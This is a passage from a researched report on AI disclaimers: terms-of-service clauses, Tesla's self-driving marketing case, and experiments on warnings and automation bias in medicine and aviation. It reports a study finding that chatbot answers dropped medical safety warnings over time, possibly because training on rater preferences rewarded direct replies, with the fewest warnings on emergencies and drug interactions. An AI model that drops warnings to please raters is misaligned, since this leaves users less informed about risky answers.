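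Some of the mockery was unfair. Office Watch points out that the clause covered Copilot for individual users, not all versions. The terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into the company's office software, unless a particular app or service states otherwise. TechRound contrasts the clause with chief executive Satya Nadella's praise for Copilot's accuracy on an earnings call in January 2026, but Nadella was talking about Microsoft 365 Copilot.

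Microsoft's explanation accounts better for why the line was written than for why it stayed in. In its summary of changes to the October 2025 terms, Microsoft said it had "rewritten and reorganized" them to be clearer and simpler. The same edition added rules for letting Copilot carry out tasks and for shopping through it, neither of which is entertainment, but kept the line. That may have been an oversight, or a lawyer may have thought the line was useful and seen no reason to remove it.

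Microsoft's sentence came close to the kind of "fiction" label that Volokh expected AI companies to avoid, but it appeared in a document that few customers read. Microsoft could have cited it in a defamation case, though it would probably have been a poor defense, because the same terms also describe Copilot as trying to give "good answers."

Microsoft markets its AI products as practical tools, not as entertainment. On copilot.com, which its consumer terms cover, the company described Copilot in November 2026 as "AI built to help you get things done." In marketing to business customers in October, Microsoft (2026) promoted a tool for building "more capable, reliable agents."

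### Advertising a use and disclaiming it

A firm can advertise a more reliable product and warn that it makes mistakes without contradicting itself. A system whose accuracy improves from 85% to 95% still gets one in 20 answers wrong. Anthropic says it is working to build "reliable" AI systems in the same document where it disclaims any warranty of reliability. The first statement is about a goal and the second is about a legal guarantee, so a reader could accept both.

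The conflict is sharper when a company sells a product for a use and then tells customers not to rely on it for that use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. People consult experts largely because they can't check the answers themselves, yet OpenAI's terms forbid users to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

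OpenAI's *Service Terms* contain a similar instruction for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for medical organizations. Users should "always verify" its information and should not rely "primarily or solely" on its output in decisions about a patient. They also must not use it to analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The wording closely follows an American law that exempts some software for clinicians from medical device regulation. To qualify, software must not analyze such images or signals, and it must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on them. The resemblance suggests OpenAI's lawyers had the exemption in mind, though the instruction may also be good medical advice.

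Customers who followed every instruction to verify output would find many AI products less valuable than advertised. Checking takes little effort for some tasks, such as writing code that automated tests can check. But when checking takes more effort than the answer saves, the developer can sell the product only to people who ignore the instructions to verify or trust it more than the terms advise.

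### The disappearance of medical warnings from answers

Users are most likely to notice a warning if it is inside the answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted such warnings in answers from models released from 2022 to 2025. They gave the models 500 medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. They then searched the answers for phrases telling the user that the AI wasn't a doctor or couldn't replace professional advice.

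AI models included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022, but in only 0.97% in 2025. For medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Most of the 2025 models gave no disclaimers.

The fall is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how much any one company changed its policy. The later years include models from companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which had no chatbots in 2022. The study searched for set phrases, so it may have missed warnings that were worded unusually. It also looked only at the text of the answers, so it didn't count the notice that many chatbots display under the text box.

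These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI firms generally want users to trust them less. A firm that wanted this would keep the warning in the answer, beside the claim a user might act on. According to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, OpenAI declined to say whether it had deliberately reduced the warnings and pointed to its terms of service, which make users responsible. That reply is consistent with a company that thinks its terms give it enough legal protection and sees no need to repeat the warning where people would read it.

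Better models explain part of the decline. The study found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. If a model warned less because it was wrong less often, its users would lose little. But an honest system would keep warning about its riskiest answers, and MIT Technology Review reports that the models were least likely to warn users about emergencies, drug interactions and laboratory results, where a mistake can do serious harm quickly. They warned more often about mental health, a subject on which AI companies had faced public criticism.

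The warnings could have disappeared without anyone ordering their removal. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer a direct reply to one that begins with a paragraph about seeing a doctor. A model trained on those ratings would gradually stop including that paragraph. The loss may also be smaller than it looks, because these were general disclaimers, not targeted warnings. Experiments can test whether such notices change what people do.

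### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," which suggested that the car could drive itself. The features could steer and brake, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's website stated that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

In 2022 the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Tesla defended itself partly by pointing to its warnings. The department said the disclaimer contradicted the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and did not remedy the violation. The Munich court reasoned similarly about false headlines.

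Tesla began calling the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024, while the case was pending. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the company's earlier marketing had been deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California, but the department gave the company time to correct its advertising first. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

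The new name puts the warning where buyers see it. Tesla may have had other reasons, including the end of the product's "beta" label, but it had kept the warning out of the name for years and changed the name only after the state threatened its ability to sell cars. The case shows that a regulator can make a company lower expectations in its marketing as well as in its fine print. The case did not require Tesla to improve the system's driving. A chatbot company could settle a similar case by renaming its product without reducing its error rate.

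### Strategy or honest warning

Firms may be lowering trust in their contracts to limit liability and raising it in their advertisements to win customers. That would explain the pattern, but the contracts and advertisements would look much the same if every firm were honest, because contracts are supposed to set out a product's limits and no one expects an advertisement to list them all.

Warnings inside medical answers have faded over time. If this had happened only because the models improved, the developers could also have relaxed their contracts, perhaps by guaranteeing some level of accuracy for tasks their systems now do well. The consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft contain no such guarantee. In its 2026 terms, OpenAI says it is "constantly working" to make its services more accurate and reliable, but it still requires users to check the output and bear the risk of using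 it.

A defender of the firms could reply that contracts change slowly, as the Copilot clause shows, and that no sensible lawyer gives up protection voluntarily. Both points are fair, but accepting them also means accepting much of the strategic explanation. A warning in every answer might reduce sales, while one in the terms has almost no effect on them, so a firm can end up keeping only the warning in its terms without planning to deceive anyone.

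The firms' conduct therefore gives little support to the idea that they profit from users' distrust itself. A record of having warned people protects them, and it benefits them most when the warnings don't discourage anyone from using the product. Internal documents about why a company removed or kept a particular warning would be much better evidence of its intentions, and discovery in *Starbuck* could produce some.

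## Experiments on whether disclaimers change what users do

A warning under the chat box protects users only if it changes what they do. In experiments, the usual one-line notice had little measurable effect, although a differently worded disclaimer helped on one task. Warnings about particular answers often worked better.

### From noticing a warning to acting on it

*The Transparency Trap*, whose own survey had only 52 respondents, describes models of compliance with product warnings in which people notice a warning, understand it and then act on it. Some people drop out at each step. If two-thirds of the people who reached each step completed it, about 30% would act on the warning. An AI disclaimer adds a fourth step, because a user who checks an answer must also find the error.

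Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that messages using fear to change behavior were generally effective, and more so when they included information on how to deal with the danger. The disclaimer "Check important info" includes no information on how to check. The comparison is loose, though, because a small line under a chat box is unlikely to frighten users.

Repetition can also weaken a warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes "alarm fatigue," in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. If a system shows a notice with every answer, users have more reason to ignore the notice as the system improves. When the system is right 85% of the time, 85 of every 100 notices are false alarms, and when its reliability rises to 95%, 95 are.

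Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best on new users and in short interactions, and suggest showing them only when error rates are particularly high. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, likewise recommend limiting warnings to failures that are common or serious. Both papers report online experiments that took participants 10 to 15 minutes, so neither can show whether a warning still affects users who have seen it a thousand times.

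### Doubting, checking and relying

A warning can fail in several ways, and many experiments can't distinguish between them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence by separating reliance from two steps that may come before it, skepticism and verification. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. A user can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without finding an error.

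All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two skepticism. So when users follow a wrong answer despite a warning, researchers often don't know whether the users never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. This matters because a more prominent warning might help users who never doubted the answer, but it would do nothing for those who checked and missed the error.

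Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organizations to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because the review's coverage of general warnings relies mostly on two papers, both of which tested ChatGPT's own wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

### Tests of ChatGPT's own notice

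In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

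The paper's title overstates its result, because the estimate is so imprecise that the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether the notice helped students reject bad advice in particular.

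The notice may have affected what the students thought. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned students. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice on a broader public. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read an article. Most read a one-sided argument, written with ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some readers then saw ChatGPT's notice. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. Everyone later rated how much they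 trusted AI-generated information and how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics.

The notice had no significant effect on trust or agreement. The data on agreement fitted "no effect" almost six times as well as they fitted an effect. For trust the ratio was only about 1.6 to 1, so a small effect on trust is still possible. The longer passage lowered trust, but its readers agreed with the article's claims about as much as readers who had seen no warning. A passage praising AI systems didn't raise trust.

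A second experiment, with 620 adults, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. A longer passage about AI's faults again reduced trust, and agreement fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance (*p* = 0.071). A 77-word correction summarized the main criticisms of the theory and told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. The correction significantly reduced agreement compared with no warning, but not significantly more than the passage did. When readers saw both the passage and the correction, the article had no detectable influence.

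Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted the AI didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with its arguments. This seems likely, because someone who knows only that a source is unreliable still has to decide whether to believe each claim, and a fluent claim with a statistic attached is easy to believe.

Even the correction had a modest effect of 0.36 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.82 in a meta-analysis of misinformation corrections that the paper cites. This may be partly because the correction didn't address every misleading argument. The paper's passage on AI's faults had an effect of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.43 in a meta-analysis of similar advance warnings.

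These experiments measured how far participants agreed with statements about economic policy, rather than whether they acted on a chatbot's answer. Many people have political views on economic policy, and participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug has more reason to check the answer. The findings are therefore better evidence that general distrust doesn't remove a specific false belief than that ChatGPT's notice never makes anyone look something up.

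Zhou and colleagues found that cards describing specific risks lowered trust more than the usual disclaimer did. Their study can't show whether the usual disclaimer works, because every participant saw one or the other and no group went without a warning. It does show that the content of a warning matters. Cards about health risks reduced trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than cards about AI's risks in general. Adding an explanation of how language models produce such errors made no clear difference.

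The cards also affected some uses of AI more than others. Readers became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. Their preference for a chatbot as an emotional companion hardly changed. People who knew more about AI were more confident in deciding when to use it if they had read the cards, while people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. A developer couldn't easily copy this design, because participants had to wait five seconds at each card and then answer questions about it, which few customers would tolerate.

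### A disclaimer that worked on one task

Bo and colleagues ran the most favorable test of a general disclaimer. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made half of the advice on the LSAT questions wrong.

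One group saw only the advice. Another saw the advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the chatbot might not know the full context. A third group saw the advice with colored highlighting on words the model had generated with lower confidence. The last group saw arguments for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

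The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's original answer differed from the advice. The ratio compares how often participants followed right advice with how often they followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
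| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people follow less wrong advice, but they apparently followed less right advice too. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04). It also gave participants a better sense of their mistakes. Their confidence rose less after they switched to wrong advice than after they switched to right advice, which didn't happen in the other groups.

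The disclaimer helped less with the jar estimates. It made participants move less toward the AI's number, but they were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions generally failed to improve reliance, despite the LSAT result.

Other researchers have read this mixed result in opposite ways. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that "simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective," which is accurate for the LSAT questions but leaves out the result for the jars. Blanchard and colleagues' review cites it as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That description fits the disclaimer poorly, because on the LSAT questions the disclaimer changed what people did without significantly changing how accurate they thought the advice was.

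The LSAT result is weak evidence. The researchers calculated the ratio for three interventions, once for the LSAT and at three thresholds for the jars, and compared each with the advice-only group. Of those 12 comparisons, this was the only one below the usual 5% cutoff, with a p-value of 0.04. If the tests were independent, at least one would fall below the cutoff by chance nearly half the time. They overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

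The disclaimer also didn't make people significantly more accurate. Only 36% of all first answers to the LSAT questions were right, so a participant who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer. Because rejecting bad advice in this experiment isn't the same as catching an error, the percentages can't show whether users would reach the 27% threshold in the earlier economic example.

Still, the result may be real, and this disclaimer could have worked when ChatGPT's notice did not for several reasons. Without a warning, Bo's participants followed wrong LSAT advice more than half the time, so they had room to improve, while Kıyak's medical students rarely followed ChatGPT at all. Unlike Spearing's readers, Bo's participants had already worked out an answer and could fall back on it. The disclaimer was also part of the advice, and its wording was less familiar than a line that ChatGPT's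 users see every day. No experiment has separated these explanations. If unfamiliarity was the reason, the effect would fade as the wording became common.

Bo and colleagues also mention an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a language model. They suggest that a disclaimer might suit a tutoring chatbot that students use only occasionally.

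### Warnings about a particular answer

A chatbot's own expression of doubt can affect people far more than a standing notice. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when it began with "I'm sure it's."

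Such a large effect can do harm as well as good. The phrases help users only if the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it put "I'm not sure" before everything, people would rely less on its good answers, and they would be more likely to accept its errors if it always sounded sure.

Expressions of doubt can also improve people's own answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had participants answer medical questions with an AI search engine that sometimes expressed uncertainty. People who saw these expressions relied less on the AI's wrong answers and answered more accurately, particularly when the AI used the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). The participants in Bo's experiment who saw highlighted words got similar information in a less helpful form. The highlighting showed the model's uncertainty about which word to write,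 and a reader may not know what that implies about the answer.

Kim also led a 2025 experiment on what else an answer should contain, which Blanchard and colleagues consider the cleanest evidence on the subject. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers, as did visible inconsistencies in the AI's explanations. The review's interpretation is that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping anyone check it.

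*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) offers some support for the idea that convenience matters. It gave people medical questions, an AI's answers and prominent tools for checking them. Many participants checked often, even in the group that received no information about the AI's uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Broken or irrelevant links made some of them realize that the AI was hallucinating. Others didn't check at all, and one explained, "I trusted the AI." People who already know about hallucinations learn nothing from a general notice, but they may still use a search button in front of them.

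However, better tools for checking AI answers don't always change what users do. The *PaperTrail* system breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, then shows which claims the papers support and what the answer left out. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text with *PaperTrail* and with an ordinary interface that listed sources. The researchers trusted the AI less when they used *PaperTrail*, but they didn't change significantly more of its text.

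The paper attributes this to the time and effort editing required, and participants also found the interface cluttered. With 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the result fits Spearing's finding that trust can fall while a false claim keeps its influence, and here the users were experts who could see which claims lacked support.

### Telling users where a system fails

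A developer that can't identify individual wrong answers may still know which kinds of question its system handles badly. Cabrera and colleagues tested whether telling people this would help. They assigned 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI's suggestions, and some had the suggestions plus warnings on 10 of the 30 items, such as that the AI was right only 20% of the time on that type of item. The researchers told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 73% of these items.

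People who got the AI with warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 points on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, which people already classified correctly about 90% of the time. The AI with warnings was not significantly better overall than the AI by itself in any of the tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only large differences.

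The warning helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People working alone identified these birds reasonably well. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did significantly worse, a plain case of automation bias, and adding the warning restored their accuracy.

Warnings were less useful for detecting fake reviews, even though users could have acted on them without knowing anything about hotels. Each review was either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants didn't do this often enough to improve significantly on the flagged reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants may not have known whether to override the AI. Even with the warnings, participants did worse on the whole task than if they had accepted every suggestion.

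Much of the benefit came from the items without warnings, where people relied more on the AI and were usually right to do so. Unlike a general disclaimer, a targeted warning can reassure users about the answers it doesn't flag. Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results when they describe better error detection and reliance "across three domains." The warnings significantly improved error correction only in the woodpecker task, and the satellite task showed no overall gain.

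Participants who saw the warnings did not rate the AI as significantly less trustworthy or less helpful. Developers worried about losing customers might therefore accept targeted warnings more readily than general ones, though a study this small could have missed a modest loss of trust.

Cabrera and colleagues also argue that known failures can be difficult to fix, because modern AI models are hard to repair in one place without causing errors elsewhere and the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. They present the warnings as an interim measure while developers work on a fix. But writing a useful warning, unlike a general disclaimer, requires a developer to study its system's failures, and that work would also help it make repairs.

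### The effect on true answers

A general warning can also make people doubt things that are true. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when the same headlines were labeled AI-generated instead of human-written. This happened with both true and false headlines. The labels identified the source of a headline without warning that it might be wrong, so these studies are only indirect evidence about disclaimers.

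The paper also describes an experiment in which Kreps and colleagues used a disclaimer to tell readers that an article might be misleading and AI-generated. The disclaimer reduced Democrats' belief only in a story that suited their politics, and Republicans' belief only in a story that didn't suit theirs. Readers' politics affected which story they doubted, although the disclaimer gave them no new reason to doubt one more than the other.

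This side effect matters most when a system is usually right. In the earlier example, a disclaimer led users of the 85% system to reject 8.5 more right answers per hundred but only 1.5 more wrong ones. They are better off only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is more than about 5.7 times the benefit of acting on a right one. At 95% reliability the harm must be more than 19 times the benefit, and at 99% more than 99 times. A wrong drug dose could easily do that much harm, unlike a wrong film recommendation. If the disclaimer leads users to check answers instead of discarding them, they keep the right ones and lose only the time spent checking.

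Experiments that show people an unusually large share of wrong answers can understate how often disclaimers lead users to reject right ones. Suppose an AI gives a user 100 LSAT answers that conflict with the user's own. If half are wrong, as in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the rates they measured imply that highlighting uncertain words would stop the user from following 9 wrong answers and make them miss 7 right ones. If only 15 are wrong, highlighting would prevent fewer than 3 errors and make the user miss about 12 right answers. These figures are only illustrative, since people might respond differently to an AI that was usually right, and the measured drop in following right advice could have been due to chance.

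Applied in the same way, Bo's disclaimer would reduce the number of wrong answers users follow from about 8 to 7 and raise the number of right answers they follow from 56 to 60. If it worked that way in everyday use, it would help users at almost no cost to the developer. But the other tests of general notices couldn't have shown whether users were rejecting good answers, because Spearing's warned readers saw only a misleading article and Kıyak's cases were all ambiguous.

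## Experiments on why people told to check AI answers often do not

Most users already know that AI makes errors, and a notice telling them to check its answers leaves them to find those errors themselves. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 82% knew about hallucinations and about two-thirds had noticed one, but 49% said their trust hadn't changed. The paper also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

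One participant explained, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%." This is sensible if people check when the stakes are high and find the error when they do. In experiments, pilots, radiologists, doctors and members of the public often didn't check, and often missed the error when they did.

### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who flew without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that students with the computer had far lower response rates than those who relied on the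 instruments alone.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it, as when a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a patient never learns about a drug interaction because the chatbot left it out. The warning "Check important info" is little help to the patient, because the answer contains no false sentence to check.

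In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. People monitor a machine less closely when manual tasks compete for their attention. On this account, checking a machine that is usually right takes attention away from other tasks, so failing to check isn't simply laziness. Chatbots may worsen the problem by giving fluent explanations with their advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

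If attention is the problem, training people or threatening them with blame may not solve it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and that two-person crews made both kinds as often as people working alone. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

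The result for pilots is some evidence against the economic argument that users will check AI answers if they have to pay for errors. It suggests that liability may change how responsible people feel more easily than it changes whether they check. It doesn't refute the argument, because any consequence an experimenter can impose in a simulator is milder than a malpractice suit.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

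When a system is wrong 2% of the time, a user must check 50 answers on average to find one mistake. The table uses the earlier example, in which a wrong answer costs $100 and a $10 check always finds it.

| Error rate | Checks per error found | Cost of finding one error | Chance that 20 checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | $67 | 4% |
| 5% | 20 | $200 | 36% |
| 2% | 50 | $500 | 67% |

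At a 2% error rate, sensible users stop checking, because they would spend $500 on checks for every $100 loss they avoided. Users of the 85% system spend $1,000 per hundred answers to check them all and act on no wrong ones, while users of the 98% system check nothing and lose $200 to two wrong answers. The users of the 98% system are better off overall. But if the users are doctors and the $200 of harm falls on their patients, the patients are safer with the 85% system.

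Experience also misleads users. Two-thirds of those who check 20 answers from the 98% system will find no errors and may reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time. An error also surprises users more when it follows a long run of good answers.

People may also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Harvard professor Wolfe noted that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rarer among the patients they screen. If the same is true of AI mistakes, even users who keep checking will catch a smaller share as mistakes become rarer.

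### Radiologists given wrong AI readings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

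| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. The study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI was a fake and erred far more often than a useful product would. The table also compares good advice with bad advice and has no figures for radiologists reading without AI, so some of the fall in accuracy may reflect the help they got from correct ratings.

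A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), compared unaided reading with the use of a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without the software and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers made more errors of omission on those cases when they used the software, and their median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

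The readers handled the software's false alarms better. In 14 cases where it marked a healthy breast as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without it. Readers may dismiss bad prompts more easily than they notice missing ones. Or they may have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would also make them miss more cancers. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the study can't rule out the second explanation.

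Eye-tracking offers modest support for the attention account. When the software had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they read alone. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted." But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detected cancers. Some readers may have looked at the tumor and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

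Some of this deference is not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label. AI also helps radiologists on average in many studies. In one study that the Radiological Society of North America publicized, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women more accurately with AI support than without.

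### Physicians given flawed chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

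The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger. The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none or how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

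Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, required doctors to check an AI's sources. They built CORA on the Llama 4 Scout model to look up medical documents and cite them in its answers. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions alone and then saw CORA's answer and sources. They had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer before settling on their own.

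Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But checking often failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. Those numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to switch may have been readier to see support in a source, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference.

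In the earlier experiment by Kim, sources made people rely less on wrong answers, but a source that only looks relevant can hide an error. In the 15 cases where CORA's physicians examined the sources and still gave up a right answer, they had done roughly what an AI company's terms tell users to do.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Ordinary users have less knowledge to check AI answers against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual methods at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

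Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and most people in both groups chose wrongly.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out. Only 34.0% of the conditions suggested in the replies were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final lists, so someone choosing at random from the suggestions would have done almost as well as the users did.

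Checking would have been hard even for a suspicious user. Two people described similar symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Neither could have detected the inconsistency from their own conversation. One participant did test the model, by withholding a piece of information and later using it to judge the model's suggestions.

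All three models date from 2024 and are far behind the best ones of late 2026, but newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases without human users. They found no overall improvement in the newer models, and the best of the 22 was right 74% of the time.

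Better design may help more. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors take a history because patients can't be expected to describe their problem well when they arrive. Tan, Thompson and colleagues built an agent that gathers this information before an appointment (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). Across 866 conversations, clinicians and patients rated it above a chatbot running on the same model with minimal instructions. Preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether to make one, and neither study repeats Bean's experiment with a stronger model. But the comparison suggests that developers could fix some of the failures Bean and colleagues found without asking users to be more careful.

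### People who ignore good advice

Users also reject AI answers that are right. In a trial with 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnoses. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that AI did improve doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, but that doctors with AI still weren't clearly better than AI alone.

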